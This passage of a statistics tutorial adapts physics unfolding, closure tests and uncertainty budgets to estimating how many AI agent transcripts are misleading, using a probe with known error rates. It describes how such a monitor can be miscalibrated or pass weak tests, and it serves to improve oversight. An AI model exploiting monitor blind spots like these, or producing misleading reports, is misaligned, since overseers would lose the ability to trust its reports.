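Adding the effects in quadrature means squaring them, summing the squares and taking the square root. This is appropriate when the sources are independent and each moves the result roughly in proportion to its size. When sources are related, quadrature can overstate or understate their combined effect. At a prevalence of 50%, an error of 3 points in either the sensitivity or the false positive rate of the company's probe would move the estimate by 2 points. Quadrature gives 2.8 points for the two together. If a single cause raises both rates by 3 points,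 the estimate moves by 4 points, and if it raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, the effects cancel.

Shifts in a known direction add directly. LHCb added the 0.064 and 0.038 to get 0.102; adding them in quadrature would have given 0.074. An analyst who knows the size and direction of a shift should correct for it and include only the correction's uncertainty in the budget.

When sources of uncertainty interact or the formula is far from linear, varying them all at once is safer. Kim and colleagues did this when estimating how often two reviewers make the same criticism. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a new sample of papers, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, and repeated the correction. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They resampled whole papers because criticisms of the same paper are related. *AuAu* similarly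 resamples the test tasks and the labelled data together. This approach handles a small t − f better than quadrature does, because a low draw of t and a high draw of f can occur in the same round. It can also include systematic errors, such as a shift in f drawn from a range the analyst considers plausible.

Sometimes nobody can justify a probability for each possible shift. For such cases, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) turns limits on a classifier's error rates into limits on the prevalence. If the company knows only that t is between 70% and 90% and f is between 3% and 7%, a flagged share of 8% means the prevalence is between 1.2% and 7.5%, before sampling error. The company can't tell from these limits which values are more likely, so it shouldn't combine the limits in quadrature with the other entries.

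### Reporting correlations

Readers often want to add, subtract or average published numbers, and they need the correlations between the errors to calculate the error of the result. A reader who had only the company's two results, 4% and 8%, each with an error of about 2.9 points, would calculate an error of 4.1 points for the difference, and the rise would look like noise. If the two sets share a response, the errors have a correlation of 0.98, and including it reduces the error of the difference to 0.6 points. For the average of the two prevalences, leaving out the correlation makes the error too small, at 2.0 points instead of 2.9.

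Correlations between bins of an unfolded histogram are often strongly negative. Direct inversion of the first three-level population gives standard errors of 149 for the weak count and 73 for the strong count, with a correlation of −0.94. Ignoring the correlation would give a standard error of 166 for the total number of cases with the property, twice the correct 83, and 0.21 instead of 0.05 for the average intensity.

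The budget needs correlations for systematic errors too. For each source, LHCb changed an assumption and recorded whether the results for different quantities and data-taking periods moved together. It combined these movements into a 24-by-24 table, which it used in the final fit. A researcher with a probe could publish a simpler table, with one row for each source of error and one column for each reported number. Each entry would give the signed change in that number when the source increases by one standard error. If the sources are independent, a reader can use these rows to work out the error of any sum, difference or average of the reported numbers.

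## Testing a corrected result, and deciding whether to unfold at all

An uncertainty budget covers only the errors that someone thought of, so physicists also test an unfolded result before they rely on it. The tests below are ordered from least to most demanding, and a correction can pass the early ones and still be badly wrong.

### Folding the answer back

The test that takes the least work is to multiply the corrected histogram by the response matrix and compare the result with the raw readouts. If the gap is much larger than chance allows, the histogram is wrong. In the earlier case, a researcher unfolds 100,000 readouts with a penalty suited to 1,000 and gets 37,100 weak cases when the truth is 60,000. That estimate predicts about 33,700 weak readouts, but the probe gives 36,000, a gap of 12 standard deviations. With only 1,000 cases, the same penalty leaves a gap of 23 readouts, or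 1.2 standard deviations, which is too small for the test to detect the error.

Some corrections pass this test whatever the truth is, because they always reproduce the readouts exactly. Direct inversion of a square matrix does this, and so does the Rogan-Gladen estimate, even if the false positive rate is wrong. The test therefore needs more readout bins than true bins. Schmitt used 33 readout bins and 17 true bins for the Tikhonov fits, which left 16 degrees of freedom, so a good result should have a misfit of about 16. The over-regularized result had a misfit of 15.0 against the recorded data but 100.8 against the known truth.

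*Unfolding problem clarification and solution validation* (Gagunashvili, 2016) shows that quite different spectra can pass when folded back and compared with the data. The true spectrum had two peaks, and a simulated detector blurred 10,000 events from it. Folding back the true spectrum gave a p-value (the probability of a mismatch at least this large by chance) of 0.576. A version with a rapid ripple also passed, at 0.444, because the blur nearly erases the ripple. A version with peaks 20% too narrow passed at 0.477, but its bin-by-bin differences from the data followed a visible pattern instead of scattering evenly around zero, so it helps to plot the differences as well as add them up.

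### Closure tests

A closure test unfolds simulated readouts whose true distribution is known. In its simplest form, the test can hardly fail. If the simulated readouts are exactly Kλ, inverting K recovers λ. D'Agostini's iteration, started from the simulated truth, already predicts the readouts perfectly, so its estimate never changes. Even bin-by-bin correction, the worst method in Schmitt's comparison, passes when its correction factors come from the same simulation it is correcting.

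The equivalent test for a probe is to correct the count from its own calibration set. The company's probe flagged 180 of its 600 calibration transcripts, or 30%. The correction gives (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 33.3%, which is exactly the share of misleading transcripts in the set. Any probe whose sensitivity and false positive rate differ would pass this test, however poor the probe is.

A better version of the test uses separate cases to measure the error rates and to check the correction. In *Measurement of differential cross-sections in tt̄ and tt̄+jets production* (2024), the ATLAS experiment at CERN splits a simulated sample in two and unfolds one half with the response matrix from the other. The company could measure its error rates on half of its labelled transcripts, correct the count for the other half, and compare the result with the count from the labels. A difference well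 beyond the sampling error would suggest a mistake in the code or in the error formula.

### A truth unlike the calibration set

Two random halves of a sample have the same true distribution, so splitting doesn't reveal whether a method is biased towards that distribution. A stress test checks for this bias by changing the true distribution while keeping the old response matrix. One way to do this, described in *Presenting Unbinned Differential Cross Section Results* (2021), is to weight the simulated events so that the ratio of the new distribution to the old one rises linearly. The ATLAS analysis weights its simulation until the simulated readouts match the real ones, and counts the remaining mismatch as a systematic uncertainty. It also adds an artificial bump to the true spectrum to check whether the unfolding would recover a new particle's signal.

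For a graded probe, the stress tests should include a population with a spike at zero and one with mostly weak cases. A typical failure is an estimate that stays near the starting guess, as D'Agostini's did after ten steps on the population with 600 weak cases.

*Leaving No Matter Unturned* (2024) points out that differences in hidden variables, which the researcher doesn't unfold, can also bias the result. Suppose the company's probe flags 3% of short honest transcripts and 9% of long ones. A calibration set with two short transcripts for every long one has a false positive rate of 5%. If the population has two long transcripts for every short one, its false positive rate is 7%, and the corrected estimate is 6.6% when the true prevalence is 4%. The company can simulate this bias by changing the mix of lengths while holding the prevalence fixed.

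A corrected result can pass an overall test and still have a large bias in some bins. In *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, every quantity passed a closure test at the 5% level. The mass of the leading jet had a p-value of about 0.26, even though the bias from the unfolding method exceeded the total uncertainty in a few of its bins. The overall p-value would have misled a reader who needed only one of those bins.

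### Repeating the test to measure coverage

A single closure test may succeed by luck. Researchers on the CMS experiment, also at CERN, therefore repeat the whole measurement many times on simulated data, as Canelli and colleagues describe. Each time, they vary both the simulation and the stand-in for the real data within their uncertainties. They count how often the result agrees with the truth within its stated uncertainty.

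The 95% intervals should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. With a hundred repetitions, the measured coverage has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the estimate is biased by one of its own standard errors, coverage falls to 83%, which a hundred repetitions are enough to detect. Half that bias lowers coverage to 92%, and detecting it takes about a thousand repetitions.

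### A blind test for a probe

The company can combine these tests. Suppose it has labelled 2,000 honest and 600 misleading transcripts.

1. Draw 400 honest and 200 misleading transcripts at random, and measure the probe's error rates on them.
2. From the remaining transcripts, draw a set of 1,000 in which each has a 1% chance of coming from the misleading group. Draw two more sets with chances of 5% and 20%.
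3. Give the three sets to an analyst without the labels or the percentages. The analyst returns a corrected estimate and an interval for each.
4. Fix the analyst's procedure, repeat the draws 1,000 times by computer, and count how often the intervals contain the intended prevalence.

Hiding the labels prevents the analyst from adjusting the method until the answers look right. In many of the physics analyses that Canelli and colleagues reviewed, researchers took a similar precaution by using the real data only after the method had passed tests chosen in advance.

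Each repetition needs a new calibration draw. If all 1,000 repetitions used a single calibration set whose false positive rate was one percentage point too low, the same chance error would make every estimate more than a point too high.

The table's last two columns show how the average estimate changes if one of the probe's rates in the mixed sets differs from its calibration value.

| Intended prevalence | Share flagged | Average estimate and 95% interval | If the false positive rate is really 7% | If the sensitivity is really 60% |
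|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8% | 1% ± 3.4 | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 5% ± 3.6 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 20% ± 4.3 | 22.1% | 14.7% |

Testing only at 20% would be a poor choice, because 20% is this probe's crossover point and the uncorrected rate would pass too. A wrong false positive rate raises all three estimates by two to three points, while a wrong sensitivity matters mainly at 20%. A single trial at 5% would not reveal either error, because the interval is too wide. Over many trials, a false positive rate of 7% would reduce coverage at 5% to about 72%.

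If the calibration and test sets are drawn at random from one collection of transcripts, the rates can't differ systematically between them. The company should therefore repeat the exercise with mixed sets from a second source, such as another team's agents. Even then, the test covers only kinds of transcript that have already been labelled, so it can't show how the probe will respond after a model update or to a new form of deception.

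Only labels from the new setting can directly test whether the original error rates still hold there. *A response-matrix-centred approach to presenting cross-section measurements* (Koch, 2019) compares two response matrices by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between them in standard errors and accounts for correlations. Suppose 200 misleading and 400 honest transcripts from the new setting give a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 8%. The squared distance from the original rates is 1.4 + 3.0 = 4.4. If the rates had not changed, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 11% of the time.

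This result passes at the usual 5% level, but a false positive rate of 8% would reduce the company's corrected prevalence from 4% to zero. Koch suggests a stricter cutoff may be justified, and stresses that passing is necessary but doesn't prove the response is the same everywhere.

### Testing a hypothesis on the raw readouts

If the company only wants to know whether the flags are compatible with no misleading reports, it doesn't need to estimate the prevalence. It can fold that hypothesis forward, computing the flag rate expected under it and comparing that with the observed rate. With no misleading reports, the probe should flag 5% of transcripts, which is its false positive rate. The observed 8% is 2.7 standard deviations higher, with nearly all the uncertainty coming from the measurement of the false positive rate. If that rate may also have shifted by 2 percentage points, the excess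 is only 1.3 standard deviations, which is weak evidence of misleading reports. The test doesn't use the probe's sensitivity, so the company could calibrate the probe for it with honest transcripts alone.

Cousins, May and Sun (2016), in *Should unfolded histograms be used to test hypotheses?*, argue that this is the sounder way to test any hypothesis. They propose a "bottom-line test" for unfolding, which requires a comparison between two models to give materially the same answer after unfolding as on the raw data. The company's yes-or-no correction passes, because its estimate of 4% is 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 1.4 with the allowance for a shift, almost the same as before the correction.

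A graded probe can fail. The table shows how well two hypotheses fit the readouts (450, 345, 205), measured by the sum of squared differences, each divided by its variance. Smaller sums mean a better fit.

| Method | Misfit of (600, 300, 100) | Misfit of (200, 600, 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the hypotheses and compare with the raw counts | 1.0 | 94.8 |
| Invert the readouts and use only the error bars | 2.9 | 21.3 |
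| Invert the readouts and use all the correlations | 1.0 | 102.7 |

The raw counts decisively rule out the second hypothesis. The inverted histogram and its error bars alone give much weaker evidence, and the inverted count of weak cases, 450, is equally far from both predictions. Including the correlations restores the information. The result still differs slightly from the raw-count result because the variances come from the observed counts rather than the counts each hypothesis predicts.

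Regularization can do worse, making the corrected result disagree with the truth. With a penalty of 0.01, the estimate is 350 weak cases with a standard error of 21, so the true value of 300 is 2.4 standard errors away, even though the raw counts fit that value very well. CMS uses a version of the bottom-line test that would catch this. Unfolding can't add information, so unfolded data should never disagree with a model more strongly than the raw data do.

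Cousins and colleagues tried the test on a simple simulated problem. One hypothesis was an exponentially falling spectrum, and the other added a small excess at high values. Each simulated experiment had about 1,000 events in ten bins, with a blur half a bin wide. They compared the hypotheses on the raw counts, then on counts unfolded either by direct inversion or with four D'Agostini steps.

The answers differed, but not dramatically. Most of the difference seemed to come from the variance approximation also used in the table, and little from stopping the iteration early. This is weak reassurance about regularization, because their software started each iteration from the spectrum used to build the response matrix. In the main tests, that spectrum was one of the two hypotheses. They draw no general conclusion and leave the effect of regularization bias for later work.

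Zech (2016), in *Analysis of distorted measurements*, found that regularized unfolding biased the measured width of a peak. The true width was 0.080, and each of the 100 simulated experiments had 5,000 events. Fitting the blurred data directly gave an average width of 0.0806, and unfolding into eight wide bins without regularization gave 0.0797, but a regularized unfolding gave 0.0848. That bias is about as large as the statistical error of a single experiment. Zech concludes that regularized histograms illustrate the true distribution well but are unsuitable for quantitative conclusions.

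### Reasons to unfold anyway

Folding requires a prediction, and it can't put measurements from two instruments on the same scale. Lyons (2019), in *PHYSTATν at CERN (January 2019)*, lists comparing experiments with different resolutions as one of the few cases where unfolding seems necessary. Suppose another company's probe flags 12.2% of its transcripts, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 9%. Its corrected prevalence is 4%, the same as the first company's, although its raw rate is about 50% higher.

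Unfolded results can also be used in later analyses. For example, to estimate how much misleading reports cost it, a company needs the number of misleading reports, not the number of flags. Lyons gives the example of physicists who adjust a simulation to fit data. Without unfolded data, they would have to fold the simulation's output again at every step.

The third argument for unfolding is that, without it, physicists would have to run each future theory through the detector simulation. Lyons and Koch reply that an experiment can publish its response matrix, so that anyone can fold a new theory by multiplying its predictions by the matrix. When the matrix is uncertain, Koch supplies many plausible versions of it, calculates the probability of the observed counts under each, and averages those probabilities.

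This reply is convincing for probes, because a yes-or-no probe's sensitivity and false positive rate fit easily in a published table. The table should give both rates separately for different values of any variable that affects them, such as transcript length, because a new theory might predict a different mix of those values. Lyons recommends publishing the raw data and the matrix alongside the unfolded result and its covariances, so that readers can choose which to use.

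### Choosing a method

A researcher can work down this table and stop at the first row that applies.

| Situation | What to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People can label a random sample of the population | Collect direct labels, and use the probe to choose which cases to read | Read 300 flagged and 300 unflagged transcripts |
| The question is whether the readouts fit a specific prediction | Fold the prediction forward and compare it with the raw counts | Zero prevalence predicts 5% flagged, and the probe flagged 8% |
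| The researcher needs a count, and has measured the error rates on similar cases | Correct the count and publish the full uncertainty budget | 4%, with an interval from −1.8% to 9.8% |
| The researcher needs the distribution of a graded property, and the method has passed stress and coverage tests | Unfold, and publish the correlations and the response matrix | The shares of absent, weak and strong cases |
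| None of the above | Report the raw reading with its limits | The probe flagged 8% of transcripts |

If a graded method fails its tests, the researcher may still be able to report the average intensity or merge some levels. The last row also covers probes whose sensitivity barely exceeds their false positive rate, and SAE features that don't correspond to any concept people can label.

Even a raw reading can sometimes set an upper limit on prevalence. If the company trusts the probe's sensitivity of 80% but doesn't know its false positive rate, it can have at most 1,000 misleading transcripts, because even if all 800 flags were correct, the probe would have missed only another 200. The prevalence is then between zero and 10%, ignoring sampling error.
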